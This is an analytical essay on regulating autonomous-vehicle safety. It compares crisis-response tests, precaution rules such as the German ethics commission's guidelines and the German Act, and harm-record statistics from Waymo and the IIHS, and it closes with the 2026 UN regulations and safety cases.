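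In one of their cases, the human driver in the real crash had been going slightly below the speed limit. The simulated Waymo was driving at the limit, and the model driver took over at that speed. The model driver had a higher estimated risk of serious injury than the human driver.

The cut-in example shows how this could mislead a regulator. Suppose the gap is 20 metres. At 60 km/h the model driver avoids the collision, so an automated car that collides fails. If the automated car arrives at 80 km/h, the model driver is judged at that speed too and needs about 33 metres, so the collision counts as unpreventable and the automated car passes. This test alone would excuse more collisions the faster a car approaches. Regulation No. 157 limits the problem by also requiring precautions, namely anticipatory behaviour and, at speeds up to 60 km/h, minimum following distances.

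The driving before an emergency, which the comparison omits, can matter a great deal. Besides the 16 urgent cases in Chandler, there were 20 avoidable crashes in which the simulated Waymo was responding to someone else's mistake. It avoided all 20 without an urgent manoeuvre, so they were left out of the comparison with the model driver. In the 16 urgent cases, the Waymo's better response prevented two more collisions than the model driver's. An attentive human might also have avoided many of the 20, but the study can't show how many because it doesn't simulate how the model driver would have approached the conflict.

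*ReactBench-AD* (2026) measures how driving software reacts when an obstacle appears in its path. When the obstacle was half a second ahead, the car could not avoid a collision from its existing speed in 22% of the test cases in one dataset and 28% in another, even by braking at 8 metres per second squared. Regulators could not judge the software by its reaction in these cases, though a slower approach might have prevented some of the collisions.

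*OnCue* (2026) simulates hidden people and vehicles coming into view. In one set of 59 tests, the driving program could still avoid the pedestrian if it reacted well once the pedestrian appeared. A basic program collided in 29% of these tests, and a version that allowed for people it couldn't see collided in under 2%. Caution beforehand therefore prevented most of the collisions, even though a good reaction would have been enough to avoid them.

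Supporters of the crisis test could respond by starting the assessment before the crisis begins. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026) does this with a driving test that grades most manoeuvres on a scale from aggressive to ultra-conservative, once before another road user moves into the car's path and once after. A simulator records an approach as precisely as it records braking, so a test like this keeps most of the advantages of judging the response. But it needs a standard for how a careful driver approaches a hazard that hasn't appeared yet. Waymo's 2022 model had none, and Scanlon and colleagues suggested adding one.

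## The case for judging the precautions taken beforehand

A regulator who grades how a car approaches a hazard, as well as how it responds, is already judging some precautions, but supporters of the precaution test would go much further. By the time a collision is imminent, the company has chosen the roads, sensors and software, and the car's speed and position are set. There is often little left to decide in the last two seconds, and in some of the simulated tests in the previous section even full braking came too late. An early official version of this view comes from Germany.

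### The German ethics commission

In 2016 Germany's transport minister asked a group of experts to write ethical guidelines for automated driving. Udo Di Fabio, a former judge of the Federal Constitutional Court, chaired the 14-member Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017). The other members included professors of law and business ethics, a bishop, a retired federal prosecutor, the heads of a motoring club and a consumer federation, and executives from Daimler and Volkswagen, two companies that the guidelines would affect. The commission published 20 rules in June 2017.

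Rule 5 is the fullest statement of the precaution view. Makers must design the technology so that, as far as the state of the art allows, "critical situations do not arise in the first place". These situations explicitly include dilemmas. The means it lists include keeping cars to traffic they can control, improving sensors and brakes, warning people at risk and building "intelligent" roads. Cars must also drive defensively and anticipate trouble, with as little risk as possible to vulnerable road users.

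Rule 5 thus covers both anticipatory behaviour by the car (defensive driving) and organisational precautions (keeping the car to manageable roads). In the Santa Monica case, an investigator applying rule 5 would examine both the Waymo's speed past the queue and whether the company should have sent an empty car past a school at drop-off time.

Rule 7 applies to hazards that remain "despite all technological precautions being taken". The commission therefore included rules for the crisis, but only as a backstop. In such a situation, human life has top priority, and a car must accept damage to animals or property if that prevents injury to people. The members recognised that damage to property could itself hurt many people, for example by causing an oil spill from a road tanker or a power cut across a city. They adopted the rule anyway, because engineers could implement it and it would work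 in most cases.

The commission was more cautious about choices between one human life and another. According to rule 8, nobody can standardise such decisions or program them in a way that is ethically beyond question. The reasoning comes from German criminal law, under which a driver who kills one person to save others acts unlawfully, but a court may find that he was not to blame. The court makes that judgement afterwards, about one person in particular circumstances, and a programmer can't easily turn it into a general instruction beforehand. The commission proposed instead that an independent public agency should study accidents involving automated vehicles and draw lessons from them. It also wanted makers to report their systems' errors to a shared catalogue of hazardous situations. A crisis would then be useful mainly as evidence about which precautions to take next.

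Rule 9 bans any distinction between potential victims by age, gender, or physical or mental constitution, regardless of what the Moral Machine's respondents might prefer. It also forbids "offsetting" victims against one another, but says that general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable. The commission reconciled these two positions by comparing such programming to compulsory vaccination, which harms a few people but reduces everyone's risk before anyone knows who will be harmed.

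The comparison works well in a simple case. Suppose a crash will involve six people, five in front of the car and one to the side, and nobody knows in advance who will be where. If the car stays on course, each person has a five-in-six chance of being hit. If it swerves, the chance is one in six, so all six have reason to prefer a car that swerves. But the commission required the programming to reduce everyone's risk equally, and real traffic may not meet that condition, because people who usually cycle alone would be the one at the side more often than people who travel in full cars.

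The commission refused to conclude that a car may sacrifice one person to save several. It thought the answer might be different if all of these people were already in danger, but its members could not agree and recommended further study.

Rule 19 requires something engineers can build, a car that reaches a "safe condition" in an emergency without human help. The commission did not define that condition but hoped for a common definition.

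### What the German Act took up

Germany's Act on autonomous driving, which came into force in July 2021, amended the Road Traffic Act to allow driverless vehicles on public roads within approved areas. A person called the technical supervisor must be able to switch the vehicle off from outside (Library of Congress, *Germany*, 2021).

Section 1e of the amended law sets three requirements for an accident-avoidance system. Kirchmair (2023), in *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars*, traces each of them to the commission's rules. The system must be designed to avoid and reduce harm (rule 2). When some harm is unavoidable, it must give human life the highest priority (rule 7). When every option harms human life, it must not weigh people by personal characteristics (part of rule 9).

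The Act also requires many precautions. A state authority has to approve the area where a vehicle operates, much as rule 5 suggested. In explaining its bill, the government noted that places with ungated level crossings might be unsuitable (Bundestag, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes*, 2021). The bill also required makers to assess the risks and show the Federal Motor Transport Authority how they had done it.

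Rule 19's safe condition became the "minimal-risk state". A vehicle must enter this state if, for instance, it reaches the limits of its system or its approved area, or could continue only by breaking traffic law. The bill defined the state by the safety of other road users and third parties. The final Act added the vehicle's occupants and required the vehicle to stop in the safest possible place and turn on its hazard lights, as quoted and translated in *The German Act on Autonomous Driving* (Kriebitz, Max and Lütge, 2022).

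The legislation followed other parts of the commission's advice less closely. Vehicle keepers must store data about accidents and near-accidents, and the Federal Motor Transport Authority may use the data to monitor safety. But that authority also issues the operating permits, so it is hardly the independent investigator the commission envisaged in rule 8. The bill's list of technical requirements has no separate item for defensive driving, although a vehicle must obey the traffic rules that apply to drivers, including any that require caution. Although the commission put prevention first, the Act's most explicit borrowing from its rules concerns decisions in a crisis.

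Kirchmair complains that the Act doesn't regulate the crisis enough. It contains no general ban on weighing victims against each other and no duty to protect the larger group. If a car can't stop before hitting five people but could swerve and hit one, the maker may program it to do either. After a Mercedes representative said that the company's cars would put their occupants first, a 2022 ordinance also prohibited cars from giving the protection of people outside lower priority than that of the people inside.

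He thinks the legislature has to settle the remaining question because private companies have no right to make life-and-death decisions. He bases this on the state's duty to protect life under Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights, though he thinks the article neither requires nor forbids saving the greater number. Kriebitz and colleagues, one of whom sat on the commission, agree that companies should not decide. They also point out that the Act doesn't define "personal characteristics", so it is unclear whether a car could treat a jaywalker differently from a pedestrian who is obeying the law.

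A defender of the Act could say that it follows rule 8 in not covering such decisions, since nobody can standardise them properly. Kirchmair makes the strong reply that the car will do something in that situation whether or not the law covers it, and a car with no instruction to swerve will carry on into the larger group.

Germany has little experience from which to judge the Act. *Autonomes Fahren*, a May 2026 paper by the Bundestag's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste), reported that driverless vehicles had not yet entered the market in significant numbers, though many cities were running trials.

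### Risk in ordinary driving

Noah Goodall, an engineer at the Virginia Transportation Research Council, thinks dilemmas are a poor guide to most of a self-driving car's decisions. In *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* (2016), he discusses the trolley problem, in which a runaway tram will kill five people unless someone diverts it towards one. He grants that such cases are useful for checking whether a car's rules have absurd results. But the trolley problem has only two options, both with certain outcomes, while a real car has many options and must work with probabilities. For example, its software might have to decide whether to change lanes given a 90% chance that there is a pedestrian on the pavement ahead, a 70% chance that she runs into the road, and a 98% chance that the car's blind spot is clear.

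Goodall mainly argues that cars make ethical choices even when nobody is in immediate danger. Where to drive within a lane, how closely to follow and how much room to leave a pedestrian all affect the chance of a crash. Human drivers make these choices by habit, and their habits vary. Software can repeat the same choice in thousands of cars, so even a slight imbalance in risk will eventually cause extra crashes for some people.

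Himmelreich doubts that self-driving cars will face true dilemmas and would rather study what he calls mundane situations. Sven Nyholm and Jilles Smids questioned in 2016 whether programming a car for accidents is an applied trolley problem at all. Kirchmair cites all of these writers for the view that the trolley debate is not particularly useful here. He still wants a law on dilemmas, but he accepts that cars will mostly compare probabilities of avoiding harm rather than choose whom to kill.

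Goodall proposes that cars use risk management, the method that engineers apply to things like nuclear reactors and floods. The central quantity is expected harm, which is the probability of each bad outcome multiplied by its severity, summed over all the outcomes:

expected harm = (probability₁ × severity₁) + (probability₂ × severity₂) + …

One of Goodall's examples comes from a Google patent. A car has stopped behind a lorry that hides the traffic light, and could see the light by moving into the left lane. The patent assigns a severity of 20,000 and a probability of 0.01% to being hit by an oncoming vehicle, and multiplying the two adds 2 to the move's total score. Hitting a pedestrian has a severity of 100,000 and a probability of 0.001%, which adds 1. All the possible collisions together add 6.5. If the car was planning to turn right, interfering with the turn adds another 50. Goodall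 stresses that the figures are only examples, but they show how strongly the result depends on the value someone assigns to inconvenience.

The same method can help a car choose its position in a lane. Suppose a car is about to overtake a cyclist on its right while a lorry drives alongside on its left. It can pass close to the cyclist, in the middle of the gap or close to the lorry, or it can wait until the lorry has gone. On a scale where a death counts as 100, assume that hitting the cyclist has an average severity of 20, and that scraping the lorry has a severity of 5 and harms only the car's passenger. If the car waits, someone may run into the back of it, with a severity of 3. The table shows invented numbers of collisions in 100 million such encounters.

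| Choice | Cyclist hit | Lorry scraped | Car hit from behind | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass close to the cyclist | 20 | 2 | 0 | 410 |
| Pass in the middle | 8 | 6 | 0 | 190 |
| Pass close to the lorry | 3 | 16 | 0 | 140 |
| Wait, then pass | 1 | 0 | 4 | 32 |

Of the three ways of passing immediately, the middle position leads to the fewest collisions, 14. Passing close to the lorry leads to 19 but does less harm, because fewer of them involve the cyclist. The middle position would do less harm if the severity of a scrape with the lorry were set above 10 instead of at 5.

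The choice also determines who bears the risk. Moving from the middle towards the lorry cuts the cyclist's expected harm from 160 to 60, but raises the passenger's from 30 to 80. Rule 5 would probably favour the move, because the cyclist is more vulnerable and the passenger benefits from the journey.

Minimizing total harm isn't always fair. Goodall describes another patent, in which a car on a motorway is between a large truck and a small car. It leaves more room on the truck's side, since hitting the small car would probably do less damage. Over millions of miles, drivers of small cars would have slightly more crashes as a result, without having been consulted. If cars also left more room behind heavy vehicles, which do more damage in a crash, people who can afford only small, cheap cars might have more than their share of collisions.

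This is the best argument for the precaution test. A regulator who looked only at crises would judge the car by how it braked or steered in the very few encounters where a collision became imminent. The company's choice of passing distance affects all 100 million encounters, and in this example the worst choice does nearly 13 times as much harm as the best. The regulator could also measure that distance in ordinary driving, before the car had hit anybody.

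### How much caution is enough

The calculation can also include the drawbacks of caution. A car that waits behind every cyclist delays its passenger and the traffic following it, and it may be hit from behind. The calculation already counts those collisions. For weighing the delays against safety, Goodall quotes figures that the US Department of Transportation used in 2015, which were $9.4 million for preventing a death and $13.30 for an hour of one person's time.

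In the example, waiting instead of passing close to the lorry reduces expected harm by 108, or about 1.08 deaths in 100 million encounters. That reduction is worth about 10 cents per encounter. A ten-second wait costs about 3.7 cents per person delayed, so waiting is worthwhile only if it delays no more than two people.

Driving faster than walking pace always trades some safety for time, though many people will dislike weighing a cyclist's safety against a few seconds of other people's time. The ethics commission put the protection of individuals above "all other utilitarian considerations", which seems to rule out such a calculation, but it also denied that safety must always come before freedom. Making the calculation openly at least lets others dispute the numbers.

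Some apparent precautions are dangerous. Goodall warns that a car may stop completely when its rules don't cover a situation, which is often unsafe on a fast road. Similarly, the German government's explanation of its bill says that, depending on the traffic and the seriousness of the fault, a vehicle entering the minimal-risk state should stop at the next opportunity rather than brake as if in an emergency. A sensible precaution test would therefore credit a company for timid driving only if that driving reduced harm overall.

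It is harder to say how much caution a regulator should demand. If makers had to reduce the risk to vulnerable people as far as possible, as rule 5 seems to require, the safest course would be to keep the cars off the road. The commission used a looser standard when it discussed liability. It compared collision-avoidance systems to airbags, whose makers are not liable for a death if they did everything one could reasonably expect to minimise the risk. That standard is more realistic, but it does not specify how much caution is reasonable.

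Expected harm gives a clearer stopping point, since a company should keep adding precautions until the next one costs more than the harm it prevents. But someone has to supply the probability and severity of each harm. Supporters can fairly reply that the crisis test also depends on chosen numbers, such as the 0.75 seconds that the UN's first model driver takes to begin braking. That only partly answers the objection, because researchers could check that model against 38 real near-crashes, while nobody can directly observe on a test track whether passing a cyclist at a given distance causes three or eight collisions in 100 million passes.

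Goodall sees transparency as an advantage of his method, because investigators could ask for the car's calculations after a crash and regulators could adjust the values. This is true only if the car makes such calculations. He contrasts his method with machine learning, whose workings are much harder to inspect. A car that uses a learned network to plan its path may have no table of risks for investigators to examine.

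Using a strict ranking instead of numbers creates problems of its own. Goodall considers a car that must protect pedestrians and cyclists first, other vehicles second and objects third. If a crash with another vehicle were likely, the car might accelerate for a 1% chance of escape instead of braking and having a minor collision. Rule 7, read literally, could similarly make a car wreck a row of parked motorcycles to remove a tiny chance of bruising someone.

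Finally, precautions won't eliminate dilemmas. Kirchmair expects that with millions of cars on the road, even extraordinary situations will become more likely. Minimising expected harm gives poor answers in some of them. Goodall imagines a car that must hit one of two motorcyclists, only one of whom is wearing a helmet. A car that minimised harm would always hit the one with the helmet, penalising that rider for being careful. Goodall also warns against using the $9.4 million figure when a death is nearly certain. The figure is meant for setting priorities among safety improvements, and it doesn't entitle anyone to kill in exchange for paying that amount. He suggests making the value of a life rise steeply as death becomes more likely.

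Supporters of the precaution test can accept all this and still put precautions first. For the cases that remain, a legislature could adopt a simple default, such as Lawlor's rule against swerving when that would endanger others. Kirchmair would want a justification for that default because it would sometimes let the larger group die, and he is right that the law should give one. But the default would matter in very few crashes, while a car must set its speed and distance on every street.

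## The case for judging the overall harm record

Safe speeds, wide gaps and quick braking matter because they prevent injuries. Some people would therefore pay less attention to how a car drives and count the injuries. If a robotaxi does less harm than the human drivers it replaces, they would keep it on the road, however bad a particular crash looks.

The German Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving adopted a well-known version of this idea. Under its Rule 2, licensing automated systems is justifiable only if it promises "at least a diminution in harm compared with human driving", which the commission called a positive balance of risks. Under Rule 3, risks that engineers can't remove are no reason to keep the cars off the road if the balance is positive.

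The commission did not think a positive balance was enough. A car that met rule 2 could still break rule 5 by driving carelessly, so people who would judge only the harm record are applying rule 2 without the other rules. Rule 2 also applies at licensing, when an authority has to rely on a forecast, though Waymo has now driven far enough to have a harm record.

### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

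By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The company compares their crashes with those average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places. The counts below are calculated from the percentages and differences it published.

| Outcome | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
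|---|---|---|---|
| Crash with any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |
| Crash in which any airbag deployed | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Crash with a serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| Crash that injured a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |

Most of the difficulty is in the column for human drivers. Waymo builds it roughly as follows:

1. It takes police crash reports and annual mileage for the counties where it operates, and keeps only passenger vehicles on ordinary streets, not freeways.
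2. It counts crashed vehicles, not crashes. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there is one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed after 100. Waymo counts each of its own cars that crashes, so counting human crashes singly would make its cars look about twice as bad as they are.
3. It raises the human figure for injury crashes, because NHTSA estimates that people don't report 32% of them to the police.
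4. It gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most, which tend to be dense and to have more crashes.

On its own side, Waymo uses the crash reports that NHTSA requires, and includes crashes that were someone else's fault.

These choices affect the result, but not enough to reverse it. Without the correction for unreported crashes, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. Waymo would be no better than the average driver only if the estimated human rate were more than five times too high.

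Chance doesn't explain the result either. Waymo calculates 95% confidence intervals by treating crashes as rare, independent events (a Poisson distribution). Applying the same method to the counts in the table gives a reduction of about 79% to 85% for injury crashes and 85% to 99% for serious ones. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (2025), a peer-reviewed paper by Waymo's researchers, covered the first 56.7 million miles and found 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections, with an interval of 87% to 99%. The intervals don't allow for errors in the benchmark, and Waymo concedes that it can't easily calculate an interval for the 32% correction.

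Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) carried out an independent check, *Rise of the machines*, for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers. They read the crash descriptions that companies had sent to NHTSA between 2021 and 2024 and judged which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. They found 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless Waymo miles, a rate 68% lower than that of human drivers in the same areas. The rate of injury crashes was 81% lower, almost the same as Waymo's own figure.

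The results varied widely by city. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the overall crash rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco, and 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. Waymo's own figure for San Francisco is 90% fewer injury crashes. The two studies counted different kinds of crash, and weighting by neighbourhood may also explain part of the difference. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues report in *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems* that this weighting raised the human crash rate for San Francisco by over 30% once Waymo had opened its commercial service there. If the IIHS researchers used an unweighted rate, raising it by 30% would change their 35% reduction to 50%, still well below Waymo's 90%. The direction of these results is therefore more reliable than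 their exact size.

Koopman is more sceptical. The podcast episode *Limitations of Robotaxi Safety Claims with Phil Koopman* (2026) lists objections that include the use of human baselines from the Covid years and the counting of miles driven with nobody in the car. An empty car has no passenger to injure, so it should have fewer injury crashes even if it drives no better. Waymo replies that airbags deploy even in an empty car, and that airbag crashes fell by the same 82%. That is a good answer, but it doesn't cover crashes too gentle to set off an airbag.

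The average human driver is also a low standard, since the average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at a phone. Waymo says it can't calculate a crash rate for attentive drivers because nobody knows how many miles people drive attentively. It has made a stricter comparison with newer cars, which have better safety features. A study of insurance claims with the reinsurer Swiss Re, covering 25 million miles, found that Waymo had 90% fewer injury claims than cars from 2018 to 2021 and 92% fewer than cars in general, so the age of ordinary cars explains little of the difference.

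A regulator can't yet run this test on Waymo's competitors. Companies must report crashes to NHTSA but not mileage, and IIHS notes that only Waymo voluntarily reports its driverless mileage. IIHS president David Harkey thinks the results show that the cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale", but he also thinks the present data system couldn't monitor a large expansion.

### How many miles it takes to learn about deaths

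Injuries are common enough to count, but deaths are much rarer, and a fleet can drive a very long way without one by luck. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report for the research institute RAND, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock calculated how far a fleet would have to drive without a death before luck became an unlikely explanation.

Suppose the true rate is F deaths per mile. The chance of no deaths in n miles is then (1 − F)ⁿ, which for small F is very close to e^(−Fn). To be confident to degree C that the rate is below F, a regulator needs a clean run so long that it would have had a probability of only 1 − C if the rate were F. Setting e^(−Fn) equal to 1 − C gives

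n = −ln(1 − C) / F.

Kalra and Paddock calculated that a self-driving fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is lower than that of human drivers. They divided −ln(0.05), which is about 3, by the 2013 US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Average human drivers would cause about three deaths over that distance. The same report put injuries at 77 per 100 million miles, so a fleet with no injuries could show a lower injury rate with the same confidence after about 4 million miles.

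Waymo's 271 million miles are just short of 275 million, and at its recent pace it would have passed that figure in July. But the formula requires a fleet with no deaths, and Waymo's cars have been in at least one fatal crash, which Miller (2026) describes in *Are Waymos Really More Dangerous?* In January 2025, a Tesla doing 98 mph ran into a line of cars at a red light in San Francisco and killed someone in one of them. That car then bumped an empty Waymo.

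Each death raises the distance needed. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) proposed a method for fleets with up to ten fatal crashes. The standard Poisson limits give these distances for showing, with 95% confidence, that a fleet's rate is below 1.09:

| Deaths so far | Miles needed (millions) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 275 |
| 1 | 435 |
| 2 | 580 |
| 3 | 710 |
| 10 | 1,560 |

Even these distances would show that the fleet is better than average but not by how much. *Automated Driving System Safety* cites a RAND estimate that demonstrating a 20% improvement would take 5 billion miles. Waymo drove roughly 100 million miles in the first half of 2026, and at that pace, it would take 25 years to drive 5 billion.

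The calculation is also only a rough guide for Waymo, because the national death rate covers rural roads and freeways as well as city streets. Waymo says it has not driven enough to test deaths separately in the areas it serves.

The Waymo in the Tesla crash was waiting at a red light and was not to blame. Yet Miller reports that the crash makes up a third of the statistical case in a recent study that called Waymos more dangerous than New York's ride-hail drivers. One death in 271 million miles is about a third of the national rate, while three would roughly equal it. Over thousands of crashes, blameless cases like this affect the human and automated figures alike, but with only three crashes they can decide the result.

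The mileage provides indirect evidence about deaths. Waymo's cars had 3 crashes with a serious injury or death where human drivers would have had 58. Most things that prevent serious injuries also prevent deaths, so the cars probably kill people at a lower rate than human drivers do. But a rare fault that was nearly always fatal could add several deaths without much changing the count of serious crashes, and such a fault can't be ruled out from the present record.

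### What the average leaves out

A low average crash rate can hide dangerous behavior in rare situations. Suppose human drivers have 4 injury crashes per million miles everywhere, and an automated fleet has 0.7, except near stopped school buses, where it has 40. If the fleet drives one mile in a thousand near such buses, then over 100 million miles it has 74 injury crashes, against 400 for human drivers. That is a reduction of 81.5%. If the fleet were as safe near school buses as it is elsewhere, the reduction would be 82.5%. The difference is easy to miss, although the fleet's crash rate near stopped school buses is ten times that of human drivers. An average could hide Waymo's repeated passing of stopped school buses in the same way.

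For similar reasons, Koopman (2024) would require companies to achieve a positive balance, avoid negligent driving and avoid distributing risk unfairly. A breakdown of injuries by type of victim helps regulators check whether the distribution is unfair. Waymo's breakdown is reassuring, since injuries to pedestrians fell more than injuries overall. But the breakdown has to include the right category, and a regulator may not know which one that is until something goes wrong there.

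Some harm never enters the record. If a Waymo stops abruptly and two cars behind it swerve into each other without touching it, Waymo doesn't count the crash, because police data on human drivers omit such cases too. The comparison with human drivers also excludes freeways, and California barred the company's driverless cars from them in November 2026 (Center for Auto Safety, *Autonomously Unsafe?*, 2026). The cities where Waymo has built its record get very little snow.

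A lower crash rate per mile could still mean more crashes in total if cheap robotaxis lead people to travel more. In an example posted on The Autopian, a car website, cars are 20% safer but increase driving by 30%, so crashes rise by 4% (0.8 × 1.3 = 1.04). This is a concern for cars that are only slightly safer than human drivers. But a fleet with 82% fewer injury crashes per mile would have to drive more than five times the miles it replaced before injury crashes increased.

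Software updates are a more serious difficulty. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers, Koopman (2025) points out that every update, and every change in where the cars drive, may invalidate earlier experience. Waymo pools data from all its releases, partly because smaller samples would give less certain results.

The record so far suggests that updates haven't made the cars worse on average. Waymo's figures through December 2025 show about 0.71 injury crashes per million miles. Subtracting those totals from the latest ones gives a rate of about 0.6 for the first half of 2026. At the present scale, a month of driving would probably reveal an update that doubled or tripled injury crashes. It would provide almost no evidence about deaths, because average human drivers would cause only about 0.2 deaths over the same distance. Anyone who relies on the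 old record for new software is therefore also trusting the company to test that software properly, which is an organisational precaution.

The record also takes a long time to build. Meanwhile, people have to share the road with the cars, and most of them didn't volunteer. For ordinary crashes the harm is limited, because a regulator would soon notice a very bad system. A fleet ten times as deadly as human drivers would kill someone about every 9 million miles, so the deaths would add up long before the fleet reached 275 million miles.

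### When caution costs lives

Supporters of judging the overall harm record reply that the other tests can punish a system that saves lives. Airbags are their best precedent. Scanlon and colleagues cite estimates that deploying airbags had killed 320 people in the United States by 2009, while frontal airbags saved about 50,000 between 1975 and 2017. A regulator who looked only at the 320 deaths might have banned airbags.

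The same could happen with robotaxis. Suppose a regulator responds to one terrible crash by suspending Waymo's whole fleet for a month, and human drivers cover the 17 million miles it would have driven. On Waymo's figures, that would mean about 50 more injury crashes. The true number would be lower, because some passengers would take a bus or stay at home, and nobody would need to replace the miles driven without passengers. But the suspension would still probably hurt more people than it protected.

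The neurosurgeon Jonathan Slotkin has made this argument most forcefully. He compares Waymo's results to a clinical trial that researchers stop early because the treatment is plainly working, according to CleanTechnica's *Why Autonomous Vehicles Need Billions of Miles* (2025). Slotkin (2026), in *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage*, argues that slow adoption is holding back a technology that could save tens of thousands of lives a year. In 2024, 39,345 people died on American roads, so his estimate assumes that automated cars would replace most driving and do as well on rural roads and freeways as Waymo does in cities. The trial comparison is also imperfect, because a drug, unlike driving software, stays the same after approval. The CleanTechnica article counters that the trends can't be trusted until the cars have driven billions of miles.

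Slotkin's argument is a convincing case against keeping Waymo's cars off city streets until they are perfect, but a much weaker defence of any particular thing the cars do. Engineers redesigned airbags to reduce the danger to people sitting too close, even though airbags were already saving far more people than they killed. Similarly, a regulator can order a company to fix how its cars behave near schools while letting the cars keep driving elsewhere.

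### Failures too large to wait for

Counting harm works when failures are frequent, separate and small enough to learn from. Peter Ladkin, replying to Koopman in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, linked RAND's conclusion to older work by Butler and Finelli and by Littlewood and Strigini on software whose failure could be disastrous. Aircraft engineers commonly aim for less than one catastrophic failure of a system per billion flight hours. Demonstrating that rate with 95% confidence would take 3 billion hours without a failure by Kalra and Paddock's formula, or 34 years of non-stop flying by 10,000 aircraft. Authorities have to approve an airliner long before then, so they examine its design and how its makers developed and tested it.

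Robotaxis could also fail on a large scale, because thousands of cars run the same software. A bad update or a cyberattack might affect them all on the same day, whereas the formula assumes that each mile carries a small, independent risk. Suppose a fleet saves 50 lives a year, but each year there is a 1% chance of an attack that kills 10,000 people. The expected loss is 100 lives a year, twice what the fleet saves. Yet there is about a 90% chance that ten years will pass without an attack, and the fleet's record will look excellent until one happens. A regulator who wants to prevent the attack has to examine beforehand how the company protects its cars and releases its updates.

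## Can precautions be written into rules? The UN regulations on automated driving

In June 2026 the UN's vehicle forum, WP.29, adopted two sets of rules for automated driving, UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26. Like the rules for airliners, they focus on how the maker designed and tested the system. Both leave most of the work to the maker, which must organise how it manages safety, argue in writing that its system is safe enough, and keep reporting once the cars are on the road.

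It would be simpler to write precautions down as numbers. Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping, already does this for following distances. A similar rule for hidden pedestrians might require a car to be able to stop within the distance at which somebody could step out. If that distance is d, the delay before the brakes act is t and the deceleration is a, the highest permitted speed v satisfies

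v × t + v² ÷ (2a) = d.

The table assumes a delay of 0.3 seconds and a deceleration of 8 metres per second squared.

| Distance at which a child could appear (metres) | Highest speed (km/h) |
|---|---|
| 5 | 25 |
| 8 | 33 |
| 12 | 42 |
| 20 | 56 |

A tester could easily check whether a car keeps to any of these speeds, but someone has to choose the distance. At 27 km/h, the Waymo in Santa Monica was slightly too fast under the 5-metre rule but 6 km/h below the limit under the 8-metre rule. The stricter rule would also hold cars to 25 km/h beside parked vehicles at three in the morning, when hardly any children are outside. A careful driver adjusts to the time of day, the school and the queue, but a rule-writer would have to list all such cues in advance, for every country.

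Developers also have to balance caution against mobility, as Nolte, Brettin and colleagues point out in *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (2025). The UN drafters mostly left it to makers to propose and defend that balance.

### Two treaties with different effects

The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) reported the vote on 24 June as a first for fully autonomous vehicles, but the vote alone did not bind any carmaker. Regulation No. 185 belongs to the 1958 treaty, under which countries recognise each other's approvals. A notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gave the treaty's members six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation will enter into force at the end of January 2027. It will not apply in countries that object or give notice that they don't intend to apply it yet.

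GTR No. 26 belongs to the 1998 treaty, which the United States and China have joined. The regulation takes effect only through national law. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that each member should start a process to adopt some or all of the text, and that a country that finds it can't do so must explain why to WP.29 in writing.

China quickly published a mandatory national standard, on 30 July, which covers new vehicle types from July 2027 and all types from July 2028, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules. Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026) reported that the Chinese rules would build on the GTR but go into more technical detail. For example, if the person meant to take over from the system fails to do so, the car must be able to change lanes on its way to a safe stop.

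The United States may first adopt the GTR's main ideas as voluntary guidance. On 31 July NHTSA opened a year of public comment on new guidance, and GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists safety management systems and safety cases among the possible chapters. US law requires objective standards, which would make it hard for NHTSA to turn these into binding rules. Under self-certification, a company could also start selling cars before anyone outside it had accepted its safety case.

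### What the maker has to show

GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises the GTR's main requirements as a safety management system, three forms of testing, a safety case, and monitoring after the cars go into use. Regulation No. 185 is based on the same elements.

A safety management system is a purely organisational precaution. UN News (2026) reports that it must cover the driving system's full life cycle and that makers must have it audited. If an engineer discovers that low sun makes the cars misread school-zone signs, the safety management system should determine who is told, who can take the cars off the road, and who checks the repair. An auditor can test this by checking the records of the last few problems to see how long each took to reach someone with the power to act.

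The safety case is an argument about the particular car. It starts from a broad claim and divides it into smaller ones that evidence can support. A maker might defend the claim that its car poses no unreasonable risk to children outside schools like this:

1. The car knows where schools are and when children arrive. The maker has compared its maps with school timetables.
2. Beside queues and parked vehicles, the car drives slowly enough to stop for a child who steps out at any likely distance. Recorded drives show its speeds, and track tests show its stopping distances.
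3. The car recognises a child within a fraction of a second of any part of her coming into view. The maker has tested this with dummies and in simulation.
4. If one of these claims turns out to be false, the company will soon find out. It monitors how often its cars brake hard near schools.

An assessor can then look for the weakest claim, which here may be the second, because the maker has decided which distances are likely. After the Santa Monica crash, NHTSA had to ask Waymo how its cars map school zones and classify children. A good safety case would have included both answers before the cars carried passengers, though the public might not have seen them.

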